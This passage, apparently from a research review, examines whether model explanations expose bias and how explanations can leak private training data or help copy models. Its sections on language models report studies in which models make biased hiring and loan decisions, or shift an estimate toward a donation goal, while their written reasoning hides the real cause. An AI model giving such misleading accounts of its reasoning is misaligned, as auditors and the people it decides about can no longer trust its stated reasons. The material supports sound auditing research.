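Everyone in one ethnic group has an average income. In the other group, half the people have low incomes and half have high ones. If income x is coded as −1 for low, 0 for average and 1 for high, and z is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, then z = x². SHAP, in the version used earlier for the lender with the four scores, gives z a share of zero because the lender's formula doesn't use it. Yet the lender approves half of the second group and nobody in the first. An auditor who checked only averages and correlations would also miss this disparity, because both groups score 50 on average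 and the correlation between z and income is zero.

A well-meaning developer can produce a similar result by removing a trait's direct influence. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, trained a model to predict whether people earned over $50,000 a year, then retrained it so that sex had no direct effect on the output. The attribution for sex fell to zero. But the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. The new model relied more on marital status and family relationship, which carry much of the same information.

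Begley and colleagues therefore use Shapley values to divide up the gap itself. If f(x) is the model's output for a person, the inputs' shares Φ add up to the difference between the groups' averages:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{group B}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{group A}]$$

At the lender with the four scores, group B averages 59 points and group A 41, a gap of 18 points. Giving everyone a random postcode would close the gap, while giving everyone a random income would leave it unchanged because the groups have the same incomes. The method therefore attributes all 18 points to the postcode. An auditor who knows each applicant's group can use this to decide which input to investigate.

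This kind of detection gets harder when two inputs are closely related. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a proxy for a protected trait and an innocent input that matter about equally. If an auditor examines a single trained model, SHAP's ranking of the two is as reliable as a coin flip, since retraining on the same data with a different random seed can reverse it. With three protected traits, each with its own unstable proxy, the auditor would get all three rankings right only one time in eight. The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions. This requires the training data, and the result describes what such models usually do rather than what the model in use does.

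### What surveys conclude about explanations and fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined claims in 175 articles. They conclude that a low attribution for a sensitive trait is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal outcomes between groups. One reason it isn't sufficient is that a model can use proxies for the trait. It isn't necessary because groups can differ in the facts that a model uses, and the model might have to take the trait into account to approve them at equal rates. Deck and colleagues also found that many articles didn't specify which kind of fairness explanations would help achieve, or how. They recommend treating explanations as one tool among many.

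*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that explanations strongly support fairness. It cites a study that applied LIME to models predicting whether young offenders would reoffend, which showed that the models relied largely on static variables (facts about a person that don't change). The survey calls LIME essential to finding this bias.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model applies the same criteria to different groups. But they also give a good reason to look beyond outcomes. Two loan applicants might be identical except for their ethnic group, and both might be approved, although the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. Approval rates wouldn't reveal this. If an auditor suspected it, they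 could raise the debt entered for both applicants by the same amount and see whose score fell further.

### Hiring decisions with innocent-looking reasons

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a SHAP chart but can still leave out factors that influenced the answer. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early evidence. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave stereotyped answers and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Lanham and colleagues tested how much models' answers depended on their chains of thought, and found that the dependence varied between tasks and was often weaker in larger models.

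Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same problem in hiring. They gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as the candidate's name, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, which worked almost perfectly when the prompts were simple.

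The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding the name of a company such as Meta, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, the model could accept only candidates in the top 10%. Interview rates favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men by up to 12 percentage points. The racial gap in Mistral's model grew from 2 points to 11. The effect was hard to predict, as three commercial models showed no gap in the Meta version when asked for reasoning before the decision, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

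Karvonen and Marks found no sign of the bias in the written reasoning. They searched it for keywords and had another model review it, and found no case in which race or sex was given as a reason. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and the model never acknowledged the signal in its reasoning. They suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on difficult problems that a model has to work through step by step. Screening a résumé is easier, and almost any résumé contains plausible reasons for either decision.

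Removing names wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

What did work was editing the models' activations. The researchers compared average activations for text about Black and white people, and took the difference between them as a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction:

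$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here v is the activation, u is the unit-length direction, v · u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. If the average is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, every activation ends up at 2 along u, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked for the universities, although the researchers had found the directions using other text. That supports their view that the models were responding to race and not just to a university's prestige. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could try it only on four open-weight models. Their prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters would normally supply.

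### A search for biases that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks had decided in advance to test race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test, using only black-box access:

1. **Propose.** The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and gives a language model three from each. That model suggests facts that might influence decisions. It doesn't see any decisions, so they can't affect its suggestions.
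2. **Vary.** For each suggestion, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the fact and one that removes or reverses it. Another model rejects pairs that differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the suggestions.
3. **Filter.** The program drops any fact that the model under audit already gives as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. **Test.** The model decides both versions of many applications. The program counts how often the decision changes in each direction and tests whether the imbalance could be due to chance.
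5. **Check the reasoning.** Among the cases where the decision changed, the program again drops the fact if more than 30% of the responses give it as a reason. It reports whatever is left as an *unverbalised bias*.

The program starts with a small sample and doubles it at each stage, stopping early when the answer is clear. This saves about a third of the queries.

The statistical test in step 4 is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision. If b pairs change in one direction and c in the other, its usual form is

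$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in how formally they are written. In 60 pairs it approves only the formal version, and in 30 only the informal one. Formal writing therefore raises the approval rate by (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or three percentage points. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 30² ÷ 90 = 10, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 0.16% of the time. But a program that tests many facts will find some flukes, so it divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of facts. The result would be significant if the program tested 20 facts, which sets the threshold at 0.25%, but not if it tested 50, which lowers it to 0.1%.

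Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The effects are in percentage points:

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured minorities | Other findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | 1,336 | Five models (2.8–5.1) | Five models (2.7–5.1) | One model favoured Spanish speakers (4.0) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Five models (1.5–2.8) | Two models (2.0–6.0) | Three favoured good English (2.1–4.8); two favoured formal writing (3.3–4.4) |
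| University admissions | 1,500 | Three models (2.6–6.0) | Four models (2.6–5.8) | None |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the debt was too high for the income, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debt. Either explanation would look reasonable to an auditor who saw it alone. Across all the loan applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

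Grok's ordinary responses mentioned one race-related factor 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of these mentions were denials, such as calling an applicant's background irrelevant to the loan. The program counts a denial as a mention, so a model could pass even if its response dismissed a factor that affected its decision.

To check the program, the researchers instructed a model to apply known biases. The program detected 85% of the biases the model did not disclose and correctly excluded all those it disclosed. In five runs on one model's loan decisions, the program found a bias related to sex every time and one related to English four times.

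Only 67% of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance. The program also can't find a bias that no language model suggests, and it doesn't determine whether a bias is wrong. A lender might defend taking clear English into account, while a regulator might call it a proxy for nationality. Still, an auditor would have a measured effect to argue about, which the written reasoning had not given her.

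### Other countries and newer models

The preference for women and minorities isn't universal. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés contained no names, but most listed languages, hobbies and volunteer work typical of a particular ethnic group and sex. The models tended to favour résumés with signs that the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man. Languages revealed ethnicity, and hobbies and activities revealed sex. Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision didn't consistently make the results fairer, and it made some models more biased. An auditor who relied on the American findings could look for bias in the wrong direction.

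Older tests of chain of thought often put a hint in the prompt and checked whether the model admitted using it. Recent models tend to ignore the hints, so these tests reveal less than they used to. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for the influence of the models' own preferences. In one test, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with an estimate of 54 million and revised it repeatedly until it reached 36 million. A summary of its reasoning described an intermediate estimate as an honest answer that didn't depend on the donation. Qwen's models more often admitted that they were trying to benefit the good cause.

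In another test, closer to an auditor's work, AI agents graded answers that all came from the same model but carried the names of different models. All the agents gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and mostly didn't disclose the labels' influence. Auditors who delegate reading to AI agents, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, could remove such labels first. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the effects are small and that some of their tasks are artificial. They also designed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank companies fairly.

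### When explanations did help

Explanations have worked better when the faulty cue was easy to recognise. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, studied models that identify sounds. Their method finds the moments in recordings that influenced a prediction and looks for recurring sounds, which a person then reviews. The method reliably exposed the shortcuts the models had learned, such as using laughter to detect applause.

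This case differs from the study with the dog photographs in two ways. The method collected evidence from many recordings, so the reviewer didn't have to find a pattern by examining explanations one at a time. Also, anyone can tell laughter from applause without being warned to listen for it.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this second condition matters. The researchers asked 350 people to judge loan applications with help from a model that was biased against women. For some participants, the model used the applicant's sex directly, and for others it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. A chart of each input's influence helped people notice the bias when the chart listed sex, but not when it listed the university.

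Noticing the bias wasn't enough to correct it. With either model, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions. The researchers then told participants that the model was biased, and told one group which universities were associated with women. People in that group who also had the charts became better at recognising the unfairness and approved more women. The participants were members of the public, and a trained auditor might have suspected sooner that the universities indicated gender, but she would still have needed enrolment figures to confirm it, which a chart of the model's inputs doesn't contain.

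## Where explanation conflicts with secrecy, privacy and security

Somebody may have good reason to protect the information an auditor asks for, such as enrolment figures, applicants' ethnic groups or a more detailed explanation. Trustworthy-AI frameworks list explainability, privacy and security as separate requirements, but improving one can weaken another.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) helps show where privacy and explainability conflict. Privacy requires a model to behave almost identically whether or not its training data included a particular person, while explainability requires people to see how the model's output changes when its inputs change. A company that describes those changes precisely may also reveal something about the training records.

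### Who was in the training data

In *membership inference*, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether an organisation used it to train a model. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, knowing that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, carried out the first extensive tests of whether explanations help an attacker do this. They concentrated on explanations that give the *gradient*, meaning how fast the output would change if each input changed slightly. Training tends to push the boundary between one answer and another away from the training cases. Small changes to a training case therefore hardly affect the output, and the numbers in its explanation stay close to zero. A new case is more likely to lie near the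 boundary, where the numbers are larger and more varied. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if

$$\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar{\phi})^2 \le \tau$$

Here φᵢ is the explanation's number for input i, φ̄ is the average of those numbers, and τ is a threshold. Suppose one customer's explanation is (0.1, −0.1, 0) and another's is (2, −1, −1). The sums of squared deviations from the average are 0.02 and 6, so with a threshold of 1 the attacker would pick only the first customer.

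Half of the records in the tests came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Model's accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the attack work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

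The attack worked on two models that did much better on their training data than on new data. It failed on the two that did about equally well on both, and on photographs, whose gradients vary too much from one image to the next. A lender whose model uses a few dozen inputs and predicts well for new customers may face little risk from this attack.

Explanations that list the most influential training examples were much riskier. When the data had many input features, Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the whole training set by requesting enough of these explanations. Members of minorities were especially exposed, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

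### Counterfactuals and the limits of added noise

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They found no kind of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. They argue that researchers should compare how well the same attacker does with and without the explanation, because a new attack may succeed for reasons other than the explanation.

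In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) compared an attack with and without counterfactual explanations. Against a model that classified brainwave readings, the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker also received counterfactuals.

They then tried the standard defence, *differential privacy*. The developer adds random noise during training to limit how much one person's record can affect the result:

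$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one person, M is the training procedure, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Ignoring δ, one person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely when ε = 10.

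With differential privacy at ε = 3, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%, and Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that explanations can substantially undermine differential privacy. But the counterfactuals may have added much less than 52 points, because an attacker who is right 27% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time.

The result also depends on how the company produces its counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an explanation calculated only from a differentially private model can't weaken the formal privacy guarantee. But the tool in this experiment also used the original training data, which the noise didn't protect. For the guarantee to hold, a company has to protect the explanation tool as well as the model.

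Blocking access to the model isn't enough to protect privacy either. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) inferred training-set membership from a set of counterfactuals alone.

### Explanations that reveal the person they describe

An explanation can also reveal the data of the person it is about, even if the company never trained on her record. The linear lender's score is 3 × income + 4 × neighbourhood wealth. If the average income is 2 units, an applicant with an income of 1 gets a SHAP share of 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 for income. Anyone who steals her letter and knows the weight and the average can calculate her income as 2 − 3 ÷ 3 = 1. The explanation doesn't reveal her age, because the lender ignores age and its share is always zero.

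Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values allow this kind of reconstruction for linear models. Luo and colleagues did it approximately on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex better from explanations than from predictions, even when the model used neither trait, because other inputs were proxies for them.

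Differential privacy in training doesn't help here, because the applicant's record isn't in the training data. The danger is that someone other than the applicant reads her letter, so a company or auditor that stores explanations should treat them as personal data, restrict who can read them and delete them on time.

### What protection cost in a fraud model

Banks that detect fraud together have to protect their customers' transactions and still explain why the model flagged a payment. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) examines how SHAP explanations reveal whether a record was in the model's training data, but not whether explanations help criminals avoid detection.

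The researchers used 10,000 card transactions, half of them fraudulent. They first trained a single model on all the training data. In a second setup, three simulated banks each trained a model on their own records and combined the models without sharing those records. The researchers then limited the size of each explanation and added random noise to it. For comparison, they added the noise to the models instead.

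| Arrangement | Attack accuracy | Top ten inputs kept | Rank correlation with original explanations | Fraud detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One central model | 61.67% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.901 |
| Combined models | 51.58% | 100% | 0.980 | 0.899 |
| Combined, noise in the explanations | 49.75% | 80% | 0.793 | 0.899 |
| Combined, noise in the models | 49.92% | 70% | 0.762 | 0.504 |

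Guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50% and a detection score of about 0.5. Adding noise to the models therefore made fraud detection useless, while adding noise to the explanations left detection intact but displaced two of the ten most important inputs. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) similarly treats a model's usefulness as a third goal that developers must balance against privacy and explainability.

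The experiment doesn't show that the noise was necessary. Random guessing on the 1,200 test cases would usually score between 47% and 53%, and the attack on the combined models already scored within that range without any noise. The central model did leak, but the researchers had deliberately tuned it to overfit, and they didn't try noisy explanations on it. The results also come from a single run with an attacker who didn't adapt to the defence.

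The noise probably degraded explanations of single transactions more than the table suggests. Gul and Homayounvala treated each explanation as a vector of 40 numbers, capped its length at 0.8 and set ε to 1.2. If the scale of the noise was simply 0.8 ÷ 1.2, the noise added to one explanation would typically be about seven times as long as the explanation. An overall ranking could still be largely accurate because averaging many explanations cancels much of the noise, but an auditor investigating one blocked payment would have only a single noisy explanation.

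*HXAI* (2026), a study of smart electricity grids, supports this worry. It found that adding noise to SHAP values centrally often changed the ranking of the inputs or reversed their signs. If a sign were reversed, the auditor would think a fact had counted against a finding of fraud when it had counted towards one. *HXAI* proposes combining explanations in stages instead, which kept the ranking and signs stable in its tests.

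Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, report a much smaller trade-off. They tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, either by adjusting the methods' settings or by limiting extreme values, removing weak ones and adding noise. Explanations lost at most 3.3% of their utility on average. But the researchers measured utility by how little an explanation changed when the image changed slightly, and a stable explanation can still be false. Their attacker also had an unusual advantage, access to some of the model's actual training images. A simpler attack identified at most 0.52% of training images when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, so the original danger may have been small.

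### Bias tests need the data that privacy law restricts

Privacy can also make outcome testing harder. The lender with the four scores approves 60% of group A and 90% of group B, but nobody can calculate those rates without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The GDPR tightly restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. Sex and age aren't among them, so discrimination on those grounds is easier to test for. A lender that protects its customers' privacy by never recording ethnic origin also prevents itself from discovering ethnic discrimination.

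A narrow exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines that exception and the underlying conflict between non-discrimination and data protection. The Digital Omnibus replaced the exception with the broader Article 4a, which is not limited to providers of high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

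The processing must be "strictly necessary", and *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires a provider to establish first that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Orrick lists further safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, controlling access, limiting onward sharing and deleting the data on time. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection authorities had asked in January for strict necessity, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

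Orrick points out that Article 4a permits bias testing but doesn't require it. A lender that doesn't want to know whether its decisions are biased can therefore leave the exception unused. The limits on sharing may also make it hard for the lender to give the records to an outside auditor. The lender could calculate the approval rates itself, but then the auditor would depend on the organisation she is auditing. She could reduce that dependence by writing the code and watching it run on the lender's computers.

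### How explanations help competitors copy a model

A company may also want to keep its model secret from competitors. Oksuz and colleagues found more studies of model copying than of any other attack. In one, by Milli and colleagues, copying an image classifier with 95% accuracy took ten queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only the answer. In another, by Aïvodji and colleagues, about 1,000 queries with counterfactuals produced a copy that agreed with an income model 93% of the time.

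Explanations that help an auditor often also help a competitor copy the model. The linear lender's closest counterfactual raised income by 0.6 and neighbourhood wealth by 0.8. An auditor can tell from this that the lender uses neighbourhood wealth, but a competitor can also work out that the two weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several diverse counterfactuals, but Aïvodji and colleagues found that diversity made copying easier.

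In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare what different kinds of access reveal. They think access to the training procedure is the most likely to expose trade secrets, though it reveals little about how the finished model behaves. They prefer to let auditors query the finished model, perhaps with a cap on the number of queries, since anyone could reconstruct the model with enough of them.

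### Showing the secret to fewer people

One remedy is to show the secret only to a court or regulator, as the EU's Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. An expert can then compare the explanation with the formula. But the expert also needs evidence that the company uses the formula it handed over, which is why the Vienna expert wanted other customers' scores. This process can be slow. CK won in an Austrian court in 2019 and was still seeking her explanation in 2025.

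Another remedy is to let auditors examine confidential material on the company's premises, as OpenAI did when it invited METR's investigators to its offices. The AI Office can also carry out on-site inspections of the systems it supervises, under powers that Orrick says the Omnibus clarified. Auditors who work on site can follow up on what they find, but they may not know what the company has left out. METR's investigators noticed the gaps in their data, but other auditors might miss them.

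### Proving an explanation without showing the model

A third remedy uses cryptography, so that nobody outside the company has to see the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built such a system for LIME:

1. The company publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
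2. For each application, the company and the customer both contribute to the random numbers that LIME uses to make altered copies of the case. The company therefore can't keep drawing new copies until it likes the explanation.
3. The company returns the decision, the explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the calculation is correct without revealing the weights.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

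With ExpProof, the decision and the explanation must both come from the model the company committed to. This solves a problem in *XAudit*, where the auditor couldn't tell whether a company was using a different model to answer her.

With the standard versions, producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. One of these versions averaged 1.17 minutes per proof, so a lender with 10,000 refusals would need about eight days on one such server. Some explanations are uninformative because all the altered copies get the same decision. To avoid this, another version first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision, but it took 4.85 minutes per proof.

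The models were tiny, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models had five or six decision trees. Larger models would take longer, and these tests are no evidence that the method is practical for a large language model.

A valid proof also does not guarantee a good explanation. Suppose the lender with the four scores commits to reporting only the most important input. Near the refused applicant, LIME gives about 30 points to income and 20 to postcode, so her letter omits postcode even though the proof is valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations before committing to it. Ruling this out would require a separate proof about the training.

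| Arrangement | What it can establish | Time | What it leaves unverified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure to a court or regulator | Whether the explanation matches the formula supplied | Years in CK's case | Whether the company uses that formula |
| Supervised access on the premises | What the model and records contain, as far as the auditor can look | Six days for METR at OpenAI | Whatever the company leaves out |
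| ExpProof | That the committed model and LIME settings produced the explanation | Minutes to produce and under a second to check, for tiny models | Whether the model is fair and the explanation complete |

The arrangements could work well together. A regulator could inspect the model once on the lender's premises, and customers could then use the commitment to confirm that later decisions came from that model.

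### When the explanation goes to an auditor

Many of these conflicts depend on who receives the explanation. Competitors can't copy a model from explanations that only an auditor sees, provided she keeps them confidential and doesn't work for a rival. Membership leakage also matters much less if she is already entitled to see the training data. The fraud team could then give her the original SHAP values and keep the noisy version for everyone else. She could also run a membership attack herself to test whether the company is protecting the people in its data.

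Explanations given to an auditor still pose a risk to the people they describe. An auditor who collects thousands of refusal letters creates another database that someone could steal, and Oksuz and colleagues recommend restricting auditors' privileges for reasons like this. Auditing also makes the conflict over sensitive data worse, because an auditor testing for discrimination needs data on people's ethnicity, which a member of the public reading an explanation doesn't need.

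A company can't give its explanations only to auditors, because refused applicants have their own legal right to an explanation. A lender could give an applicant a short letter and give the auditor the scoring table. This would protect the scoring formula, but the applicant would then rely on the auditor to check that the letter was true and didn't leave out a factor such as postcode.
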